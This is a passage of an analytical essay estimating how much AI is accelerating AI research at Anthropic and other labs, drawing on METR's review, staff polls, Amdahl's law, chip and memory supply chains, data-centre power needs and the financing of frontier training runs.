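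METR's estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version had a central estimate only slightly under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and what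 it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

### More chips, more staff or easier tests

AI companies keep adding chips and people, so faster progress isn't necessarily due to AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Its reasons are redacted, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

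Ruling out training compute leaves experimental compute. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. More ideas need more chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic therefore had a strong incentive to expand its experimental compute in step with the help from AI. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

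software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the research labour and the company also doubles its experimental compute, software progress doubles. With compute unchanged, progress would be only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The size of the correction depends on how far Anthropic's experimental compute actually outgrew its earlier trend. But the correction isolates the part of the speed-up that would remain on a fixed number of chips, which is the part the software loop depends on.

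The tests could also exaggerate the change. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Companies train their models on many such tasks, so scores could rise faster than research ability. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could have a similar effect on the comparison.

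### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024.

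The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* earlier estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged. If scripts that people run once and throw away also count, the share is harder to measure but probably nearer to 90% than to 50%. The eightfold figure for lines per engineer measures quantity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced over 800 fixes for one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years, so Anthropic probably would not have done it without AI.

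The code figures are still some evidence about productivity. Kwa (2026) reasons that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher spent half their time coding, and every result needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, the researcher could produce only twice as many results, and so only twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise in code means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of the code is worth less than before. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling, and its weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was.

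A broader measure is the share of all research and development that AI performs, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from 1% in March. The 26% may not include the most important work. Two months later, METR still found that AI could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there.

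Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgement with its researchers'. In real work sessions from early 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

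Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these percentages do not mean that Claude chooses better than a researcher. The improvement over five months is more informative, though each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points and the judge was also a Claude model.

### Why self-reported speed-ups overstate the effect

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, staff were estimating in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence.

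People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial with software developers in early 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but it could not determine by how much in a later trial because lower pay had changed who took part and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. In a separate METR survey of AI use (2026), METR's own staff gave lower estimates of how much AI helped them than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier results. A first look at people's public work suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

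METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse answer options and how it framed the questions. An outside estimate made before the announcement of Mythos Preview is much lower than the poll's. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

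Even an accurate answer would describe only the work that people do with AI. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the effect on the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half the work four times as fast. That half now takes 12.5 days and the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 62.5 days and the overall speed-up is 1.6.

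| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 4 times as fast | 12 times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 7.7 | 20 |

The remaining work includes waiting for training runs, deciding which results to trust and reviewing code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Amdahl's law is too pessimistic if researchers can reorganise their work around tasks that have become easy, for example by running many quick experiments instead of one carefully planned one.

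Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, instead starts from the doubled pace of progress and estimates how much researchers must have sped up. Some of the progress in capabilities comes from training compute, which is growing no faster than before, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, which brings her estimate to about 10 times.

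This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the match depends on weighting labour and compute equally. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, labour would have to rise by the cube of the acceleration, or 8 to 27 times. If part of the acceleration came from extra experimental compute, as Tadepalli argues, labour would have to rise by less.

### How companies divide their compute

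Whether AI researchers or experiments limit progress depends partly on how many chips each gets. Epoch AI estimated a split of 90% for experiments and 10% for final training at OpenAI in 2024, before companies ran large numbers of agents. OpenAI has since reported that the share of chips used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold within six months.

The share of OpenAI's compute used by AI researchers has grown a hundredfold, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it rose from 0.01% to 1%, they still use very little of the compute. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, they use about as much as the final training runs did in 2024, and the share can grow at most another tenfold. After that, OpenAI can add AI labour only by getting more chips or making its models use less compute.

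Suppose a company uses 900 of its 1,000 units of research compute for experiments and 100 for final training, then moves 200 units from experiments to running agents. Its experimental compute falls by 22%. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research effort, the agents must raise the company's research labour by about 65% to make up for the lost experiments. If they raise it fourfold, research effort is about a third higher than before.

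Outsiders know little about how AI companies currently divide their compute. Anthropic's proposed measurements include this allocation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Whether the faster pace would last

A one-time speed-up can look like the start of an explosion for about a year. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, so that *r* is 1, and that a company triples its research effort every year by adding staff and chips. Algorithmic efficiency then also triples every year. At the start, AI multiplies the research effort by four, and the multiplier stays at four from then on.

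| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency without AI help | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Efficiency with a constant fourfold boost | 1 | 9 | 33 | 105 | 321 |
| Growth over the year, with the boost | | 9-fold | 3.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.1-fold |

In the first year, efficiency triples twice instead of once, doubling the pace of progress. In the second year, progress is only about 1.2 times as fast as before the boost, because the company has already used up the easier ideas. The company stays about 15 months ahead permanently, but growth returns almost to its old rate. METR's estimate covers only one year, so the doubled pace could be the first year of such a pattern.

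For efficiency to keep tripling twice a year, the boost from AI would have to triple every year, and for growth to keep accelerating, it would have to rise faster still. The boost reported in the staff polls rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, which is about 6.6-fold a year. But that is a gain in labour, and research also needs experiments. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, the boost to research effort would grow about 2.8-fold a year, and with a weight of one-third, about 1.9-fold. Both are below the required 3-fold, so the pace in this example would slowly fall even if the polls were right. The two polls are also hardly comparable, since one reports a median from a survey and the other an average of emoji votes.

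Other evidence suggests that the change will last. The newer unreleased models continued the steeper trend, and METR saw no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, although the details are redacted. A second year at twice the old pace would be much stronger evidence than the first, because it would mean AI's contribution was growing fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It still would not show that the software loop can sustain itself on a fixed number of chips, since Anthropic has been adding chips the whole time.

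## Industry data: chip production, the cost of compute and electricity

Anthropic and its competitors can keep adding chips only if a few suppliers make more of them every year and there is enough electricity to run them. If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, growth in the supply of chips and electricity determines how fast algorithms improve.

### More chips, better chips and longer use

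Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. By this measure, Epoch AI puts average growth in the world's stock of AI chips at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though newer figures are lower. It reports that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

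The total can grow faster than the additions for a while because it starts small. If companies add 1 unit of computing power in the first year, and each year after that add 2.5 times as much as the year before, the total goes from 1 to 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4. It grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold, approaching 2.5-fold. So 2.5-fold is a better guide to growth over the next few years than 3.3-fold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by July 2026.

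*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines rose 2.5-fold a year. Each year, companies used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast, so about half of the growth came from better chips.

Training compute for leading language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate. Roughly a factor of two therefore has to come from how companies use the machines, for example from longer training runs and less precise arithmetic, though the comparison is loose because the two figures cover different periods. Neither of these sources can last. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the usual formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left. Lengthening a run from one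 month to three triples its compute once, and companies can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely.

AI companies can also outgrow the chip industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world total triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five, after which they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

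### What compute costs

The amount of computation a chip can do per dollar of its price has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a gain of about 32% a year. Chips have also become more expensive. Nvidia's best chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the newer one did 17 times as much computation per dollar. The general trend would give only about a fivefold gain over those six years. The newer chip's use of less precise arithmetic may account for part of the difference.

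The price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. When chips are scarce, their owners can charge more for them even as the hardware improves.

Chips also do more computation per watt every year, but Epoch AI gives two inconsistent figures for the improvement. One is 40% a year, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Epoch AI's example fits the lower figure better, since Nvidia's B200 from 2024 is about three times as efficient as the A100 from 2020, a gain of about 32% a year.

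Compute per dollar and compute per watt each improve by about 30% a year, so chip spending and power use have to grow at nearly the same rate. To triple its compute in a year, the industry needs 3 / 1.3 ≈ 2.3 times as much power. If it keeps tripling compute every year, yearly spending on chips also has to grow about 2.3-fold each year.

### The production chain

An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of fast memory. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make processors on silicon discs called wafers, and three other companies make the memory. TSMC then joins processors and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

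| Step | Main suppliers | Recent output or capacity | Growth | AI's share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | about 65 in 2026 | 30% planned for 2027, another 30% under study for 2028 | not known |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | 3.2–3.5 million in 2025 | nearly 25 TSMC building projects, some for packaging | about 12% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 120,000–140,000 a month by the end of 2026 | over 90% |
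| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | sales of $35 billion in 2025 | up from $18 billion in 2024 | over 90% |

The 2025 figures and AI's shares come from Epoch AI, which covered the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The packaging target for 2026 is less reliable because it comes from VoxBooster, a website that credits it to TSMC and the trade newspaper Digitimes.

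**Lithography machines.** Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print chip features smaller than a virus. ASML (2026) says it can build about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to raise that to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. ASML started building a second large campus in September and is looking for ways to expand further in 2028 and beyond.

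**Leading-edge wafers.** Phones, personal computers and networking equipment use most leading-edge wafers, so AI companies can get more by outbidding other buyers, but only up to the total supply. If AI's use of these wafers doubles every year while total output grows by 25% a year, AI's share rises from 12% in 2025 to 19% in 2026, 31% in 2027, 49% in 2028 and 79% in 2029. Doubling again in 2030 would require more wafers than the industry produces.

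Expanding wafer production takes longer than outbidding other customers for existing supply. A new chip plant takes two to three years, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. TSMC has raised its planned investment for 2026 to $60–64 billion, according to *TSMC's US$100 billion bet* (Chen, 2026). On its October earnings call, covered in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), the company described plans for 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad for advanced chips and packaging. They include an extra plant for 3-nanometre chips, the type that Nvidia's Rubin uses. It should start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects its second plant in Arizona to open earlier than planned, in the third quarter of 2027.

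**Advanced packaging.** TSMC has expanded packaging much faster than wafer production. Its packaging capacity, taken at the middle of each range, grew from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. If it reaches 130,000 by the end of 2026, it will have grown ninefold in three years. TSMC still described packaging capacity as tight in July 2026, according to 金融界's *台积电：人工智能相关需求极其强劲 未来三年资本支出将显著高于过去三年* (2026).

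**High-bandwidth memory** sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. It accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, up from about half at the start of 2024. Newer chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three makers of the memory are effectively sold out. Sales nearly doubled in 2025, but higher prices may explain part of that increase.

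### The tightest link

Memory is probably the tightest constraint on chip production now. According to Epoch AI, the main bottleneck was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 and then became memory, and it expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines, which suggests that they can't buy enough memory at the market price. Leading-edge wafers are likely to become a more serious problem over the next few years.

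2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives a similar order of bottlenecks: packaging in 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, wafers and memory from 2026, and EUV machines from 2028 to 2030. The two accounts differ about 2024, but in both the bottleneck moves towards steps that take longer to expand.

The memory shortage matters especially for AI agents, because a model needs a lot of memory to keep track of a long task. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute soon, especially for agents, along with higher prices for the best models and more effort to run models efficiently. Yet Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run agents recently rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power rose 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also counts memory and the connections between chips. So the number of AI researchers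 that companies could run may have grown faster than the number of experiments those researchers could carry out.

AI could speed up some steps in the chain more than others. It can help engineers design chips, and it could find the causes of defects so that more of the chips on each wafer work. But if 80% of the chips already work, removing every defect yields only 25% more working chips. Making and packaging a processor takes about 16 weeks, mostly for physical processing that better software can't easily shorten. AI has even less effect on how long it takes to build a chip plant, at least until robots can do much of the construction. The chip technology loop could therefore improve each new generation of chips well before the chip production loop delivered many more of them.

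### The cost of a gigawatt

An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and servers, networking and cooling add to that. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has a power capacity of 1.1 GW, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. This works out to about $32 billion per gigawatt.

If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $6.4 billion a year without interest. Running it at one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $0.6 billion a year, or about 9% of the combined cost of equipment and electricity.

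Electricity's share could be even smaller at data centers that use Nvidia's chips, since New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own, which are cheaper. The share would also be smaller if equipment at the frontier is useful for less than five years, which it may be. In Epoch AI's sample of chips, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Spreading the equipment's cost over 3.9 years instead of five lowers electricity's share to 7%.

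A delay in getting power can cost a company much more than the electricity itself. If finished equipment sits idle for one year of its five-year life, the company loses about $6.4 billion worth of use, ten times the yearly electricity bill. To avoid that delay, it could pay almost 15 cents more per kilowatt-hour for five years, bringing the price to about three times the usual level, and still break even. Expensive on-site generators can therefore be a better choice than cheap grid power that arrives a year late.

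The largest data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer sites also have better chips.

These records show only what the fastest builders can do in the best locations, while the whole industry needs many such sites at once. A grid connection may require new transmission lines, gas turbine makers may have long backlogs, and residents may oppose a data centre or the power plant next to it. Paying more shortens only some of these delays, and one missing permit can hold up $32 billion of equipment. National averages can also understate the problem, since spare power in one region is of little use to a site in another.

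### How long threefold growth could last

The next calculation starts from 20 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the total at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. OpenAI's 1.9 GW was 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, which implies a total of about 13 to 19 GW, so 20 GW is a reasonable round number. The table shows how much power the industry would need at the end of each year if chips become 30% more efficient annually.

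| Yearly growth in compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 46 GW | 107 GW | 246 GW | 567 GW | 1,309 GW |
| 2.5-fold | 38 GW | 74 GW | 142 GW | 274 GW | 526 GW |
| Twofold | 31 GW | 47 GW | 73 GW | 112 GW | 172 GW |

The United States uses a little under 500 GW of electricity on average. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI. At that share, threefold growth would require about 177 GW in the country by the end of 2028, over a third of its current total use. Twofold growth would require about 52 GW, which would take a large but not implausible construction programme.

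Chip production sets a separate limit. According to the notes on Patel's interview, it takes 3.5 EUV machines to make 1 GW of AI chips. About 700 machines should exist by 2030, enough for 200 GW. Since the machines stay in use, the 200 GW is best understood as a limit on yearly production, and it assumes the machines make only AI chips.

With threefold growth, the industry would have to add 139 GW in 2028, which would take about 490 machines. Based on the notes, about 275 machines existed at the end of 2025, and ASML's plans would bring the number to about 535 by the end of 2028. AI would then need about nine-tenths of them, leaving almost none to make chips for phones and computers. In 2029 alone the industry would have to add 321 GW, well above the limit, so threefold growth could hardly last beyond 2028.

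At 2.5-fold growth, the industry would add 131 GW in 2029, which is within the limit, and 253 GW in 2030. Patel's forecast of 700 machines now looks too low, because it was based on ASML making only about 100 a year by 2030, a number ASML may pass in 2028. If ASML's output keeps growing by 30% a year, there could be about 865 machines by the end of 2030. Even if AI used all of them, they would be enough for almost 250 GW, slightly less than the 253 GW needed. Twofold growth would need only about a quarter of the machines.

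Starting from 30 GW instead of 20 makes these dates only about half a year earlier. The figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt matters more. It comes from second-hand notes and describes one generation of chips. A design that got more computing power from each wafer would raise the limit.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion from the investment required. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, growing their compute fourfold a year would require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even threefold growth would require about $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of the world economy. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI has dramatically accelerated the economy by then. The limits on investment and machines are largely independent, and both make it hard for the recent pace to continue until 2030.

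### Can high prices bring out more supply?

Past shortages give some reason to expect that suppliers can increase production. Packaging capacity almost doubled in 2025 after a severe shortage, and the shortage eased. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in those chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Orders for 2029 and 2030 also make it safer for suppliers to build. TSMC told analysts in July that nothing prevented it from expanding its capacity.

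If a supplier decides in late 2026 to build a chip plant, the plant will produce little before 2029. Until then, high prices mostly determine who gets the existing output. Suppliers must also expand together. Extra packaging capacity produces no additional AI chips if there is no memory to package, and a new wafer plant needs machines from ASML. Packaging could grow quickly partly because it started small, whereas leading-edge wafer production is already large.

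Suppliers also have good reason to be cautious, because a chip plant has to earn money for many years after the present boom. If AI companies needed fewer chips in 2029, they could cancel future purchases, but suppliers would be left with the plants.

Under ASML's plans, the number of EUV machines in use would rise by about 25% a year from 2026 to 2028. If AI's share of these machines stayed constant once AI companies could no longer outbid other buyers for more, and computing power per watt rose by 30% a year, the computing power of new AI chips would grow about 1.6-fold a year (1.25 × 1.3). It would then double every 17 months instead of every nine.

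Growth at that rate would still be exponential, but if AI research were fully automated and *r* were below 1, it would support algorithmic progress only about half as fast as today's chip growth would. A stronger response from ASML and its customers would raise the growth rate, but work on the plants needed for 2028 has to be under way soon.

A slowdown in chip production would also take time to affect the growth of total computing power. Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing power and added 60 of them in the past year. If it keeps adding 60 a year, the total still grows by 60% in the next year, then by 38% and 27% in the two years after that. Companies' compute would therefore keep growing for several years even if chip production stopped expanding, but the growth would no longer be exponential.

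## Financial data: the incentive to pay for training runs

Chip makers build new plants only if they expect AI companies to keep ordering more chips. Those orders depend on someone believing that the next, larger model will earn back its cost. The AI company pays for the model up front and has to recover the money from customers before rivals offer something as good.

### When a new model pays for itself

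Let K be the cost of the new model, m the extra profit it brings each month, T the number of months before rivals catch up, and i the monthly cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for waiting and taking the risk. The model pays for itself if:

m/(1+i) + m/(1+i)² + … + m/(1+i)^T > K

Anthropic's recent results give rough values for K and m. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) to $16.8 billion in the third (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. The economist DeLong relays an estimate that serving customers costs Anthropic less than 30 cents per dollar of revenue. At 30 cents, serving customers took about $5 billion of the $10 billion, leaving about $5 billion for research and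 training.

Suppose a new model takes two quarters of research at that rate, or $10 billion. Less than half of this would go to the final training run if Anthropic resembles the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates. Suppose also that the model raises revenue by $1.7 billion a month, which is how much Anthropic's monthly revenue grew between the two quarters. After serving costs, $1.2 billion a month remains, enough to recover the $10 billion in a little over eight months. If the company spends the money an average of six months before release and investors want a 15% annual return, recovering it takes about nine and a half months.

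| Gain or loss on the model, in billions | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices stay the same | −$3.8 | +$2.6 | +$8.6 |
| Prices and serving costs both fall 5% a month | −$4.6 | −$0.4 | +$2.5 |
| Prices fall 5% a month, serving costs don't | −$4.9 | −$1.7 | −$0.1 |

The length of the lead matters more than the cost of capital. With a 12-month lead and steady prices, the company still gains $1.1 billion if investors want a 30% return instead of 15%. If rivals catch up three months sooner, it loses $0.5 billion.

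The $1.7 billion is the least reliable number here. Anthropic might have won many of the new customers with its old models and more chips to serve them. But it might also have lost existing customers without a new model, in which case the new model was worth more than the growth in revenue.

The answer also changes quickly. In the second quarter, Anthropic's compute cost only $5.6 billion and its monthly revenue rose by $2.3 billion. By the same method, two quarters of research would have paid for themselves in under three months. Part of the difference may come from Anthropic and Epoch AI counting compute costs differently.

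### Money from customers and money from investors

| Company and period | Revenue from customers | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $4.5 billion | worse than −$8 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | +$1.6 billion (adjusted) |
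| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | about +$1.8 billion (adjusted) |

OpenAI's 2025 results come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and its third-quarter results from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 revenue is a late projection collected by Epoch AI, and its loss for that year comes from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic's adjusted profits exclude share-based staff pay and some other costs.

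OpenAI still depends on investors for its running costs. It spent $2.60 for every dollar it took from customers in 2025 and about $2.10 in the third quarter of 2026. It had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

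Anthropic's customers now cover its running costs. The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. But it will need that money, because it has signed seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion and can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. This amount equals about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

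To help pay for this, Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Tully reports expectations that the sale would raise about $100 billion and value the company at $1.8 to $2 trillion. Buyers would have little power to stop the spending by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. If shareholders think Anthropic is spending too much, their main option is to pay less for its shares.

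The large cloud companies build most of the data centres and pay for them with income from older businesses, such as advertising and online retail, as well as from AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, and Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. The cash the four companies had left after spending on buildings and equipment fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, and in the third quarter only Microsoft had any left. They will have to fund further increases from higher profits, savings or borrowing.

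Some of the cloud companies' revenue also comes indirectly from investors in AI companies. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs, and these payments exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue. Microsoft could count them as sales, but OpenAI needed investors' money to make them.

Companies also finance data centres through partners and lenders. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas and to rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Park describes a $15 billion financing package for a data centre in Hubbard, Texas, that Anthropic will use. Such deals reduce an AI company's upfront costs but commit it to paying rent even if its revenue falls short of expectations.

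### When investors hesitate

Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. A company worth $2 trillion can raise $100 billion by selling shares worth about 5% of its value, but if its value falls by a quarter, it has to sell about 6.7%.

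Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck. The two may be describing different companies, because The Information interviewed executives of three smaller cloud providers, which can't raise $65 billion in a single round as Anthropic did in May. Epoch AI's assessment also predates the autumn fall in share prices.

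Investors can also hold back by funding growth in stages. Epoch AI expects them to prefer steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns after each one. One disappointing model could therefore delay the next expansion even if most investors still believed in the long-term plan. As data centres take longer to build, investors also wait longer to see the returns.

If AI companies ran short of money, research would slow before data centres shut down. Data centres cost much less to run than to build, so companies would keep using the chips they had. If there was enough demand, they could raise cash by moving chips from experiments to serving paying customers. Even if AI-driven software progress could sustain itself on a fixed number of chips, this shift might leave it with too little compute.

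### Would cheaper algorithms cut spending?

If better algorithms halve the cost of using AI and customers then use three times as much, total spending rises by half. If they use only 1.5 times as much, spending falls by a quarter.

In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable ones, many commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Epoch AI argued that they would buy more, for two reasons. A better algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a more capable model. It also makes AI cheaper relative to human labour, so businesses replace more labour with AI. Total spending rises if AI can easily replace other things people pay for (an elasticity of substitution above 1).

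Recent spending fits this argument. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI compute grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000% a year. Each year, a unit of output therefore cost roughly a ninth as much as the year before, yet total spending more than doubled. This doesn't prove that lower costs caused the increase, because models could also do new kinds of work and investors were willing to pay for capacity well before customers needed it.

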